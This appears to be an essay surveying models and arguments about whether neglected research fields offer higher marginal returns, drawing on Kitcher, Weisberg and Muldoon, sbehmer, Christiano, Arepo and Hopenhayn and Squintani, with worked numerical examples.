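In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt compares the law with data. If effort grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be steady over time. This roughly matches the record of new drugs in the United States, where the rate of approvals has stayed steady while research spending has grown exponentially. Rescher had found the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries and inferred logarithmic returns from it. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut the cost of a product by about the same percentage, which also fits the law if the resources for learning how to produce more cheaply grow with production.

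Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. If progress follows the same pattern, having a hundred times as many people in a field reduces the difference a newcomer makes to a tenth in a young field and a hundredth in a mature one. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

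The law can also be used to estimate, from a field's record, what extra work would add. Cotton-Barratt uses medical research as an example. If resources grow by 3% a year and research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, then each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. At that rate, resources double in about 23 years and people gain about 14 months of healthy life. Gaining another 14 months would then require adding twice the resources the field has now.

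These patterns are weaker evidence for someone choosing between fields than for someone forecasting one field. They show that progress within a field takes more and more effort, but the loss of easy problems may not be the cause. Drug companies might have had to spend more on each approval because regulators became stricter, for example. Cotton-Barratt himself says it is unclear how much of the pattern in drug approvals arose because earlier researchers had already made the easy discoveries. Even if all of it did, a large field might have started with many more easy problems than a small one.

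### What other people's failures show

Earlier researchers also leave evidence behind. Suppose the hundred chemists have all used X-rays and failed, and a newcomer is deciding whether to build models.

If only one of the methods can work, as Kitcher assumes, the chemists' failure raises model-building's chance of working from 30% to 74%. If the methods are independent, the chance stays at 30%. It could also fall, since the chemists may have failed because the molecule is harder to work out by any method than anyone thought.

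In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) models this last possibility. One person is trying to solve a problem and can think up new approaches at a cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and a flawed one never works. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach takes longer to succeed on a hard problem. The solver sees only that she hasn't succeeded yet, which may mean that her approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

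If the solver knew how hard the problem was, she would work on each approach for a fixed time and then abandon it for good. When she doesn't know, she should sometimes return to one she has abandoned. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If we take his unit of time to be a year, a valid approach works after six months on average if the problem is easy, and after a year if it is hard. She spends just over a year on the first approach, then just over a year on the second, and then works on both for about seven weeks before trying a third.

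| | At the start | After the first approach fails | After the second fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Chance that the first approach is valid | 75% | 41% | 43% |

The second failure makes the first approach slightly more likely to be valid, because the difficulty of the problem now explains more of the first failure. The first approach is still no more likely to succeed in the next month, since a hard problem takes longer even with a valid approach. But the second failure reduces the prospects of a new approach by about 7% and those of the first by less than 1%. Since new approaches also take effort to find, she is better off returning to the old ones for a while.

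Wu's solver works alone, but the same reasoning applies to a newcomer who knows what others have tried and for how long. Suppose others have put five years of work into the problem in Wu's example. If they spent all five years on one approach, the chance that the problem is hard is only just over 50%, because that approach was almost certainly flawed, and work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about how hard the problem is. A newcomer with a different approach can then be about as hopeful as the first person was. If the others instead spent a year on each of five approaches, the chance that the problem is hard is 88%, and the newcomer should expect her own approach to take longer even if it is valid.

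So the same amount of failed work can be a mild or a serious warning, depending on how people divided it. In Wu's example, a hard problem takes only twice as long. If hard problems were impossible to solve, the warning would be much more serious. Wu shows that the solver would then eventually stop looking for new approaches.

### Whether scientists know enough to spread out

Kitcher's chemists can find the best split only if they know the return function for each method and how many people are using it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) object in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that scientists rarely know either. They accept that people in a small field, like the one racing to find the structure of DNA, might know what everybody else was doing, but doubt this is true of most fields.

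Kitcher had already replied to part of this objection by saying that exact probabilities are an idealisation, and that scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using a method. Muldoon and Weisberg used simulations to test how much the missing knowledge matters.

In one simulation, 500 scientists chose between an easy project and a hard one. Both had the same maximum chance of success, but the hard project needed more people to reach it. Each scientist chose the project she thought she would contribute more to. Because 500 people were more than enough for the easy project, most of them should have worked on the hard one, and most did when they could all see what everyone else was doing.

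Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how many colleagues each scientist could see. Once each could see only about a third of the others, most of them worked on the easy project. When each could see fewer than about an eighth, nobody worked on the hard one.

The same thing would happen to Kitcher's chemists. If there were only ten of them, all ten should use X-rays. So if there are a hundred and each knows of only nine others, every one of them will mistakenly conclude that there is still room for another person on X-rays.

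Disagreement about the return functions did less harm. In another set of simulations, the scientists could see everyone's choices but had different beliefs about how easy each project was. Even when a typical error was as large as the true figure for the harder project, only 7% of the scientists chose the wrong project. That rose to nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. With only 50 scientists, about 17% chose wrongly even when the errors were small, and this time too many chose the hard project.

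The damage was usually modest partly because the scientists' beliefs were right on average, so some of their mistakes cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel out if a whole field overestimated the same method.

A scientist could try to estimate how many people are working on a result from the colleagues she knows. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that this would work, because scientists tend to know others who work on similar things, and few know how large their field is.

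Their results are a serious problem for the idea that scientists will spread out sensibly without anyone directing them. They are less of a problem for someone who wants to consider crowding when choosing her own project, because she can try to find out what people outside her circle are doing. If the others have undercounted, she may find that nobody is working on the hard project.

### Searching without a map

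In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon had already proposed a model in which scientists know much less. They thought that Kitcher's kind of model suited races to a single result, such as the structure of DNA, but that most research is more open-ended. Their scientists explore a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is a possible approach to a topic, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills, which the scientists have to find by moving around because they can't see the whole grid.

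Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" try to move uphill and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" prefer unvisited ones. In the original results, ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs, but took an average of about 6,000 rounds when they succeeded. Ten followers never found both.

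This looked like strong support for avoiding crowds. The mavericks only had to notice which nearby approaches others had tried and choose something else, without knowing any return functions or counting people across the whole field. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers also raised the share of the hills the group explored from 17% to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were helping the followers find better ground.

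But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found two errors in the program. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98% of the time. Followers with nobody nearby stepped back and forth between the same two squares. Alexander and colleagues corrected both errors and reran the simulations. The table shows the share of the hills that each group had explored after 200 rounds.

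| | 10 scientists | 100 scientists | 200 scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 19% | 67% | 84% |
| Mavericks | 8% | 37% | 51% |
| Followers | 7% | 23% | 29% |

Mavericks still did better than followers, but the controls, scientists who ignored each other, did better than both. Ten controls found both peaks in every run, while ten mavericks did so in only 75% of runs. The mavericks also did not help the followers. When Alexander and colleagues recorded the two groups separately, almost all of the improvement in mixed groups came from the mavericks' own exploration.

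The corrected results show diminishing returns. The first hundred controls explored 67% of the hills, and the second hundred added only 17 percentage points. The second hundred mavericks and followers also added much less than the first. Returns diminish because the scientists increasingly arrive at squares that somebody has already visited, not because Weisberg and Muldoon gave them a return function with this shape. So the model supports the claim that an extra person adds less to a larger group, but it doesn't support a simple rule of avoiding whatever others have tried.

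Later work suggests that results from this landscape may not generalize. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but found that small changes in the scientists' rules could change the results a great deal. Alexander and colleagues tried much more rugged landscapes, where the value of one part of an approach depends on many other parts. Copying other people's improvements then made no difference on average, and sometimes did harm. Whether learning from others helps depends on the shape of the landscape, which real scientists don't know.

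Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, built a different landscape model, in which a mixture of scientists who explore new approaches and scientists who develop existing ones does have an advantage. The mixture helps only if the scientists are flexible enough to change topics and know enough about work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the greater the advantage. This fits with Muldoon and Weisberg's finding that scientists spread out badly when they know what only a few of their colleagues are working on.

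Avoiding approaches that other people have already tried carries a further risk, because those people may have misjudged them. Alexander and colleagues point out that if early visitors mistakenly report that a peak is low ground, mavericks may stay away from it for a very long time. Geologists nearly made this mistake with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, most of them thought physics had ruled the theory out, because moving the continents seemed to require impossibly large forces. A few, including Alexander du Toit, kept working on it anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did.

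## The view that a headcount is a poor guide

People who avoid a subject often have good reasons, but sometimes they are wrong, as the geologists who dismissed continental drift were. A newcomer who knows only that few people work on a subject can't tell which is the case. Some critics of using neglectedness as a guide start from this difficulty. Others argue that certain kinds of research achieve very little until many people take part, so the first person to join adds the least.

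### When an empty field is a warning

The forum writer sbehmer sets out the difficulty in a short model. Every problem has logarithmic returns, and r people are already working on it. One more person then adds

$$\frac{P+u}{r}.$$

Here P is the newcomer's estimate of the problem's combined importance and tractability, and u is whatever that estimate misses. She knows P and r but not u.

Suppose the biologist thinks two problems are equally valuable, so P is the same for both. A hundred people work on one and ten on the other. If those people chose at random, she can learn nothing about u from their numbers, and she should expect to add ten times as much in the smaller field. The usual argument for neglectedness assumes something like this random choice.

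Now suppose that everybody else shares the biologist's values and knows the true value of P + u. They will keep moving to whichever problem gains more from one more person, until both would gain the same. The larger field then has ten times as many people because its problem is ten times as valuable. The biologist had misjudged the two problems, and would add the same amount to either. She can't avoid this mistake by comparing only problems that seem equally important and tractable, because these two already seemed that way to her.

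Real researchers and funders are somewhere in between. Suppose the number of people on a problem varies partly because researchers and funders know things the newcomer doesn't, and partly because of habit, fashion and other causes unrelated to value. Let s be the share of the variation, among problems that look equally good to her, that comes from their better knowledge. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a problem with a tenth as many people as another offers her 10<sup>1−s</sup> times the marginal value.

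| Share of the variation due to others' better knowledge | None | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal value with a tenth as many people | 10 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | the same |

If half of the variation in crowding reflects real knowledge, a researcher who picks a field with a tenth as many people can expect to add only about three times as much. She can still expect to add more in the smaller field unless all of the variation reflects knowledge she lacks.

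A completely empty field is a worse sign. The logarithmic model can't describe one, because the first hour of work there would be infinitely valuable and somebody would always do it. The forty-first person on the earlier cancer question, however, adds 0.64 units, so well-informed researchers who share the biologist's values won't start on any question where the first person would add less than that. If one person has a 5% chance of answering a question, these researchers will leave it alone unless the answer is worth about 13 units. A newcomer with the same 5% chance who picks a question worth 10 units because nobody is working on it adds 0.5 units, less than the 0.64 she would have added by joining the cancer question.

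None of this is a reason to choose a field because it is large. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* pointed out that if other people have divided themselves sensibly among fields, a large field already has as many people as it should.

A related argument applies to fields where good work would be rewarded. Effective altruists often describe forecasting and institutional decision-making as neglected, yet a political scientist who made real progress on either could expect to publish it, and governments would have strong reasons to use it. Some critics conclude that these problems are probably intractable. This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that scientific careers reward useful progress fairly reliably.

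### Whether anyone has looked

Defenders of neglectedness replied to sbehmer that an investor who finds a cheap share should assume many analysts have already examined it, but a charity or research question may be neglected because hardly anyone has thought about it. In response, sbehmer said that many of the causes effective altruists compare, such as climate change and nuclear security, are mainstream, and that plenty of capable people have considered them.

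The people already working in an area may have chosen their problems badly. In *Against neglectedness*, Arepo went through a list of 76 British animal charities and found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming. Arepo expects most effective altruists to consider factory farming by far the most important near-term problem in animal welfare. If they are right, the number of charities working on an animal problem is a poor guide to its importance.

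A commenter on the essay added that people choose more carefully within a cause than between causes. A cancer researcher may compare a dozen cancer projects without ever comparing cancer with tuberculosis. If this is typical, an unpopular project within cancer research is more likely to be unpopular for a good reason than an unpopular disease is. The argument from absence is therefore a stronger reason to distrust headcounts of rival projects in one field than headcounts of whole fields.

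A newcomer can sometimes find out whether anyone has already looked into a problem that few people work on. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, publishes the names of those it considered and rejected as well as those it recommends. Donors can therefore tell a charity that GiveWell rejected from one it never considered, even if both have the same small budget. Researchers rarely publish such lists, so a newcomer may have to ask people in the field why nobody is doing the work.

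### Caring about something more than other people do

Other people may be well informed and still leave good work undone because they want different things. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact*, research notes that Paul Christiano wrote in 2014, estimates how much difference this makes. Someone who values an output K times as much as society does, but otherwise agrees with it, should expect investments in that output to do about K times as much good, by her own values, as other investments.

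Suppose the output of someone's work is a reduction in animal suffering, which she values ten times as much as society does (K is 10). Society can spend its money on many things, all with diminishing returns, and it keeps shifting money towards whatever it values most until the last dollar spent on each does equal good by society's values. At that point, a dollar can buy either ordinary goods or a reduction in animal suffering that society values equally. By her values, the dollar does ten times as much good when it buys the reduction.

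This argument doesn't use the number of people working on animal suffering. A field of ten people might not be neglected at all in Christiano's sense, while a field of 10,000 could be neglected by a factor of ten if a society that shared her values would have put 100,000 people into it.

Christiano assumes that society makes consistent choices, so that its spending reveals what it cares about. For example, one could estimate how much society cares about preventing a disaster that would kill a thousand people and do $1 billion of damage by looking at what people pay elsewhere to save lives and protect property.

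Christiano points out that a donor's advantage depends on how her values differ from those of the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause among those who still think it worth funding. Suppose she cares about animal suffering ten times as much as the average person does, and the least committed of the cause's current donors cares eight times as much as the average person does. Those donors will already have taken most of the opportunities that look good to her, and her advantage is a factor of 1.25. A small cause with devoted supporters may therefore offer much less than its unpopularity suggests.

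The result fails for work that society doesn't consider at all. If society has compared a project with others and only just turned it down, the project must be nearly as good as the ones society funds, by society's values, and so about K times as good by the newcomer's. A project that nobody has considered hasn't been through that comparison, so it might be excellent, but Christiano warns that it could also be arbitrarily bad. He advises looking mainly at opportunities that society is almost willing to take up. He makes an exception for projects that society avoids for reasons that hardly matter to the newcomer, because these may offer very good returns.

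The critics' argument from absence fails in the same case, because people who have never thought about a question haven't rejected it. People have never thought about many new research questions, and for those questions neither the small headcount nor K is much help.

### Why the reason matters more than the degree

Neglect is most useful to a newcomer when its cause is unrelated to how much good the work would do. sbehmer suggests estimating how much of a field's small size comes from other people having different values, and choosing by that part alone. In the model, this makes neglectedness as much of an advantage as it would be if everyone else had chosen at random.

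The biologist's field has ten people and its rival has a hundred. If she can trace the whole gap to society's indifference to the people who would benefit, she should expect to add ten times as much in the smaller field. If she can't explain the gap, and half of the unexplained variation reflects other people's better knowledge, she should expect to add only about three times as much. An unexplained gap would then have to be a hundredfold for her to expect to add ten times as much.

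The reason a field is neglected also affects what a newcomer should do in it. Some critics think people neglect foreigners, future generations and animals because they care less about them, and that this kind of neglect tends to last. People may also neglect a danger because they are bad at thinking about unlikely events, but this neglect often lessens as the danger becomes more obvious. These critics cite climate change and artificial intelligence as examples. In such a field, a newcomer might do the most good by getting other people started. She should also expect others to join, so the present headcount understates how crowded the field will become.

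### Methods that need a minimum number of people

So far, each extra person has added less than the one before. Kitcher also gives a return function with a different shape, for methods that make slow progress until they have a critical mass of workers. The chance of success with n people is

$$p\left(\frac{3n^2}{m^2}-\frac{2n^3}{m^3}\right)$$

until n reaches m, and p from then on. So m is the number of people the method can use, and p is its chance of success once it has them. (Kitcher writes m as a fraction k of the whole workforce N.) The curve looks like a stretched letter S. It is nearly flat at first, steepest at m/2, and flat again at m.

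Suppose that X-rays can use 20 chemists and then have a 60% chance of revealing the molecule's structure.

| Chemists already using X-rays | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points the next one adds | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The tenth chemist adds 4.5 percentage points, nearly four times as much as the second. Each chemist adds more than the one before up to the tenth, and less from the twelfth on. A newcomer who chose the least crowded of several such problems would end up on an empty one, where she would add as little as the last person to join a nearly full one.

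A funder would make a bigger mistake by spreading people thinly. Fifteen chemists working alone on fifteen problems like this one would solve an average of 0.07 problems. If all fifteen worked on the same problem, they would have a 51% chance of solving it. With these numbers, groups of fifteen also solve the most problems per person on average, so a funder with 300 chemists and plenty of problems should form twenty such groups.

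The curve also changes the choice between methods. Suppose that model-building can also use 20 people, but has only a 30% chance of success even with all 20, and that at most one of the methods can work.

| Number of chemists | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer if all use X-rays | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance if half use each method | 45% | 76% | 90% |
| Best division (X-rays, models) | 20, 0 | 17, 13 | 20, 20 |
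| Chance with the best division | 60% | 78% | 90% |

Forty chemists are enough to fully staff both methods, but twenty are too few, and splitting them evenly leaves both short. With thirty, it is better to move a few people from X-rays, where the last few add little, to model-building, so that it gets past its slow start.

If all forty are using X-rays, half of them are contributing nothing, but one chemist who leaves to build models adds only 0.2 percentage points. Ten who leave together add 15 points, or 1.5 each. Kitcher found that when chemists in a large community compete for a prize, switching alone may not benefit any of them. He suggested that laboratories could help, because a director who changes method takes the graduate students along.

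The number of people a problem can use matters as much as the number already working on it. If X-rays needed 200 chemists instead of 20, the tenth chemist would add 0.08 percentage points instead of 4.5. Oesterheld makes the more general point that return functions differ in both scale and shape, so it is hard to infer the value of the next dollar from the resources already in a cause.

### Work that pays off only when it is complete

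*Against neglectedness* describes the extreme case of problems where progress does little good until someone solves them completely. Arepo's examples include eliminating an infectious disease and developing cold fusion. Solving such a problem requires doing both the easy and the hard parts, so Arepo argues that every unit of work has the same value and that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

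But crowding can still matter, because of timing. If 50 people will keep working on a vaccine until it is finished, the 1/N rule applies, and a year of a newcomer's work brings the vaccine forward by about a week. As Arepo says, it makes no difference whether she works in the first year or the last. If 500 people were working on it, her year would save less than a day.

Things are different if the others might never finish. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who wants to clear lumps of hardened magma from her field. She can't move one alone, but she and her wife can move it together. If she assumed that a second worker would achieve only as much as the first, who moved nothing, she would never ask for help. Côté and Steuwer call this mistake "myopic marginalism" and think that effective altruists make it when they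 judge a charity by what its most recent donations achieved. Their main examples are campaigns against harmful customs, which may achieve little until enough people give up the custom.

They recommend comparing what groups of different sizes could do. In principle, Shapley values would then give each worker half the credit for moving a lump, but they think using these values in practice requires far more information about aid projects than anyone has.

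A funder who can pay for a whole team only needs to compare teams, but a single researcher has to guess whether the rest of the team will join. Suppose a project is worth 100 units, needs ten people and has none. If her joining raises the project's chance of getting a full team from 2% to 10%, her expected contribution is 8 units, minus whatever the other nine would have achieved elsewhere. If her joining doesn't affect that chance, she only fills a place that someone else would have filled. The headcount is zero in both cases, so she can't use it to decide whether to join.

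### Set-up costs, shared tools and second opinions

Šimčikas ran into a milder version of the problem while looking for neglected ways to help animals. Almost nobody was working on baitfish, the stocking of rivers with fish, or the rodents people feed to pet snakes. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) came to see this neglect as a disadvantage as well as an advantage, because the first people in a field have to gather the basic knowledge, start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of.

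Some of this work may already exist in neighbouring fields. A commenter suggested that baitfish campaigners could borrow methods from other animal campaigns. Šimčikas replied that experience of lobbying legislators could carry over, but that pressure on companies works when they deal with the public and some of their customers care about animals, which didn't seem true of the bait trade.

Šimčikas calls set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, because exploring a new cause also shows whether it is promising. These costs matter most to someone who will make a small contribution and leave. For a large funder, or a researcher who expects others to follow, the set-up work may be worthwhile because later arrivals won't have to repeat it. The three-factor formula can in principle include these effects under tractability. In a completely empty field, however, one more person is an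 infinite percentage increase, so the formula no longer gives a usable result.

A newcomer to a crowded field can use what other people have built. GiveWell could compare health charities as well as it did because researchers had already run many trials of health programmes. *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* (De Langhe and Greiff, 2010) makes this point about science in general. Scientists who share concepts, methods and a view of what counts as a solution can use each other's results. De Langhe and Greiff compare a shared standard to an operating system, which becomes more useful as more people write software for it. Returns may still diminish among people who share a standard and race to solve the same problem, as Kitcher's chemists do, but they all gain when more scientists adopt the standard, because more people then care about the problem.

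De Langhe and Greiff simulated 1,000 scientists who each chose among five standards based on personal taste plus a bonus for a standard's popularity. With no bonus, each standard attracted about the same number of scientists. With a large enough bonus, everyone ended up with one standard and stayed with it, and small differences at the start decided which one.

This is weak evidence that crowds do better science, because De Langhe and Greiff assumed the bonus and didn't model what any group discovered. It is a better objection to the argument from absence. If scientists prefer methods that others already use, a method may have few users only because a rival gained more users early on.

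Research also needs people to check it. In the cancer and tuberculosis table, finding the same answer twice adds nothing, which is reasonable only if the first answer is certain to be right. Suppose one in ten of the treatments researchers test works, and trials give a positive result for 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't.

| Independent positive trials | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
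| Chance that the treatment works | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |

A second team that gets the same result helps a great deal here, and a third helps a little. If everyone moved on after one team published a positive trial, 36% of the treatments doctors adopted on that evidence wouldn't work. The need for checking is a good reason to be the second team to study something, but hardly a reason to be the fiftieth. If the teams share the same flawed method, even the second adds much less than the table implies.

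### How often returns increase

In a recent forum post, Donny Feng argues that most real-world returns are S-shaped, because of shared infrastructure, large initial costs and learning from experience. Feng accepts that neglectedness is a useful guide for things like malaria nets, where each net helps independently of the others. One of the counterexamples is solar power, which attracts huge sums but still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng thinks more investment would speed up its growth by making panels cheaper and encouraging people to build storage.

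Solar power shows that a crowded field can still have a great deal left to do, but not that the next dollar adds more than the last. A technology can spread faster because people are spending more on it, even if each dollar achieves less. If each doubling of production cuts costs by the same percentage, as tends to happen in manufacturing, each extra panel lowers the cost less than the one before.

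sbehmer gives a more theoretical reason to expect increasing returns. A firm with increasing returns can grow, undercut its competitors and take their customers, so firms in a competitive market usually end up at a size where returns no longer increase. A research field with increasing returns may have no way to grow. It would have to convince funders that it would do better if it were larger, and they may not believe it or may not care. So a field can stay below its critical mass for years.

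Whether returns increase can also depend on how one measures progress. By sbehmer's calculation, doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. But each researcher was adding about 58,000 times as many transistors a year, which looks like increasing returns. If computer users gain about the same from each doubling, it is better to measure progress in doublings.

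Defenders of neglectedness reply that returns can't keep increasing forever. There may be a few chances to save a life for $100, but there can't be trillions of dollars' worth, because there aren't enough people to save. The problems in a field also get harder as people solve the easy ones. So increasing returns are a good reason to distrust a very small headcount, and a reason for a funder to consider paying for a whole group. They are a weak reason to join a field that already has thousands of people, unless nobody can use the work until it is finished.

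Money and people can also raise each other's value. Arepo finds it strange that 80,000 Hours listed $8 billion a year of American government spending as an argument against working on climate change, since an entrepreneur wouldn't avoid an industry because investors were putting money into it. In a comment on Arepo's essay, 80,000 Hours suggested measuring the resources in a field by the square root of funding times the square root of talent. Four times as much money would then double what each person has to work with. But if progress depends on the logarithm of those combined resources, one more person adds the same amount of progress regardless of funding. On those assumptions, someone deciding where to work should count the people in a field and ignore its budget.

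### A brief look at the opportunities

Arepo's most practical claim is that even a shallow investigation of a cause is much better evidence than a headcount. Christiano agrees that, in principle, a detailed study of the available opportunities and their costs always supersedes his own calculation, but he gives three reasons to use the calculation anyway. First, people have to choose which skills and other resources to build up long before they know what opportunities they will use them on. Second, they can't investigate everything, so they need a way to decide where to look. Third, precise estimates are usually impractical even after a careful look, so people rely on what others have chosen to do, and it then helps to know how others' values differ from their own.

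sbehmer objects that if headcounts predict marginal value badly, they are no better for deciding where to look. But a weak guide is still useful when looking is expensive. Someone who spent a week on each of a thousand possible causes would need about twenty years. If a tenfold difference in crowding is worth a threefold difference in marginal value on average, she will do better to start with the less crowded causes than to pick at random.

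She also needn't ignore the headcount once she has investigated. Suppose an estimate based on the headcount is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and one based on a brief investigation by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the best combined estimate gives the investigation about four-fifths of the weight and the headcount about one-fifth. Arepo would then be right that the investigation counts for much more, but including the headcount would still improve the estimate.

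The investigation also has to cover what other people are likely to do. One commenter defended neglectedness by arguing that in a crowded field, somebody else would probably have done the same work. Arepo answered that this depends on how nearly full the field is, and that a newcomer may be harder to replace in a large field with a third of the people it needs than in a small one with half. That is a fair objection to comparing raw numbers, but a newcomer also needs time to learn a subject. A gap she notices today in a field of a thousand capable people may be gone before she is ready to fill it, while the same gap in a field of ten could last for years.

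## How researchers spread themselves when each chooses alone

How long such a gap lasts depends on what other researchers want. If ambitious people dislike competition, they may leave crowded problems on their own, and a newcomer would have little need to think about crowding. Kitcher and the philosopher Michael Strevens have argued that the desire for credit spreads scientists out, but several economists have built models in which it leads too many of them to work on the same problems.

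### A prize for finishing first

Kitcher imagines a second group of chemists, who want the structure of the molecule only because whoever finds it will win a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. Each chemist who joins a method makes it more likely to succeed, but also competes with the others using it for the prize. Once enough chemists are using X-rays, the next one has a better chance of winning if she builds models, even though models are less likely to work.

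Using the earlier figures for a hundred chemists, with a 60% limit on X-rays and a 30% limit on models:

| | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone maximises her own chance of the prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| Best split | 57 | 43 | 83% |

The selfish chemists do nearly as well as they could. They do worse with methods that need a critical mass, because a chemist who switches methods alone may not benefit. In the earlier example of forty chemists who all use X-rays, chemists benefit from leaving only if at least eleven leave together.

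Science has a prize of this kind in the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule serves to divide effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. In Romero's summary of the argument in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), the winner takes all the credit because the winner contributes everything and a second discovery adds nothing.

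To see why crediting only the winner might help, suppose X-rays have a 60% chance of working, models have an independent 30% chance, and both are equally fast. If every success earned credit, the X-ray group could expect twice as much as the model-builders. Under the priority rule, the model-builders can win only if X-rays fail or come second, so they get the credit 21% of the time and the X-ray group gets it 51% of the time, about 2.4 times as often. This is closer to the ratio of their contributions, which is 3.5, because the X-ray group adds 42 percentage points to the chance of an answer and the model-builders add 12.

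Romero objects that the first discovery contributes everything only if it is right. When researchers repeated published psychology experiments, only about 39% gave the same result. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in early-stage cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Other scientists had cited the studies that Amgen couldn't repeat about as often as the ones it could. The priority rule also gives a second team almost no credit for checking a result, so such checks may stay neglected even when they are very useful, as in the earlier example of medical trials.

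Credit goes to whoever the community thinks was first, and that belief depends on how news travels. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that this undermines the view that the priority rule fairly rewards people for the benefits they produce.

A big prize can also attract people to a race in which they make little difference. Dynomight's *Winner take all science* gives the structure of DNA as an example. If Watson and Crick hadn't worked on it, Linus Pauling, Rosalind Franklin or someone else would soon have published the structure, so the pair's choice of problem may have mattered much less than their fame implies.

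Kitcher's selfish chemists have the same problem in a mild form, since 72 of them use X-rays when 57 should. One more chemist would then raise the chance that someone finds the answer by 0.08 percentage points if she used X-rays and by 0.36 if she built models, but her own chance of the prize is about 0.8% either way. If she used X-rays, most of that chance would come from cases where a colleague would otherwise have won.

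### Too many people on the most rewarding problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show how this leads a research community to choose its problems badly. In their simplest example, two researchers choose between two problems. Suppose the problems are worth 3 and 2, one researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance of solving it. If they choose the same problem, they share the expected reward equally.

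| | Both on the richer problem | One on each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward on the richer problem | 1.125 each | 1.5 |
| Expected reward on the other problem | – | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Both choose the richer problem, because leaving it would reduce either one's reward from 1.125 to 1.0. But a researcher who stays adds only 0.75 to the total, since her colleague alone would produce 1.5 of the 2.25 they produce together. The other 0.375 of her reward would have gone to her colleague. If she moved to the other problem, she would add 1.0 to the total.

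When the other problem is worth between 1.5 and 2.25, both researchers choose the richer one even though they should split up. Below 1.5, both should work on the richer problem, and above 2.25, one of them would leave it without any encouragement, so self-interest does no harm in either case. If the other problem is worth 2, a grant of slightly more than 0.125 to the researcher who moves would be enough to separate them, and would raise the total by 0.25.

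The biologist faces the same temptation. If everyone working on a question shares the credit equally, she can expect 2.14 units of credit from joining the forty people on the cancer question and 1.36 from working on tuberculosis, although she would add about twice as much value in tuberculosis. If all 45 people in that example chose by expected credit, they would all work on cancer, because nobody would start on tuberculosis until 64 people were on the cancer question. The 45 would produce about 90.1 units of value, whereas 34 on cancer and 11 on tuberculosis would produce 95.5.

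People who seek credit move between problems until the average reward per person is the same on every problem they work on, but the total value is highest when one more person would add the same value to each. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that in the standard model of a patent race, this puts too many researchers on problems with high returns and too few on the rest. They estimate that the best allocation would be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one if researchers never moved on to another problem. They assume that the values of problems follow a particular statistical pattern, in which a few are worth far more than the others.

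A problem can offer a high return just because it is easy or cheap to work on, so it can attract too many people while a more valuable but harder problem attracts too few.

### Starting again, and leaving good problems for later

The losses can be much larger when researchers do move on. If a hundred people are working on a problem and one of them solves it, the other ninety-nine have to learn a new problem. A newcomer considers how much effort it will take her to start again, but she has no reason to consider that her joining makes everyone else more likely to have to start again soon.

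The other effect is on timing. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so someone choosing for the whole community would be in less of a hurry. A researcher competing with others can't save a good problem for later, because someone else will take it.

Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, one researcher working on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two have a 1/2 chance between them. With only one period, the expected total is 1.5 whether they split up or both choose the richer problem. With two periods, and both working on the best remaining problem in the second, the expected total is about 2.55 if they split up in the first and 2.5 if both start on the richer one. But each researcher expects 1.25 if both start on the richer problem, and only about 0.90 if she alone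 starts on the other. In a large community, a researcher gets almost none of the benefit of leaving good problems open.

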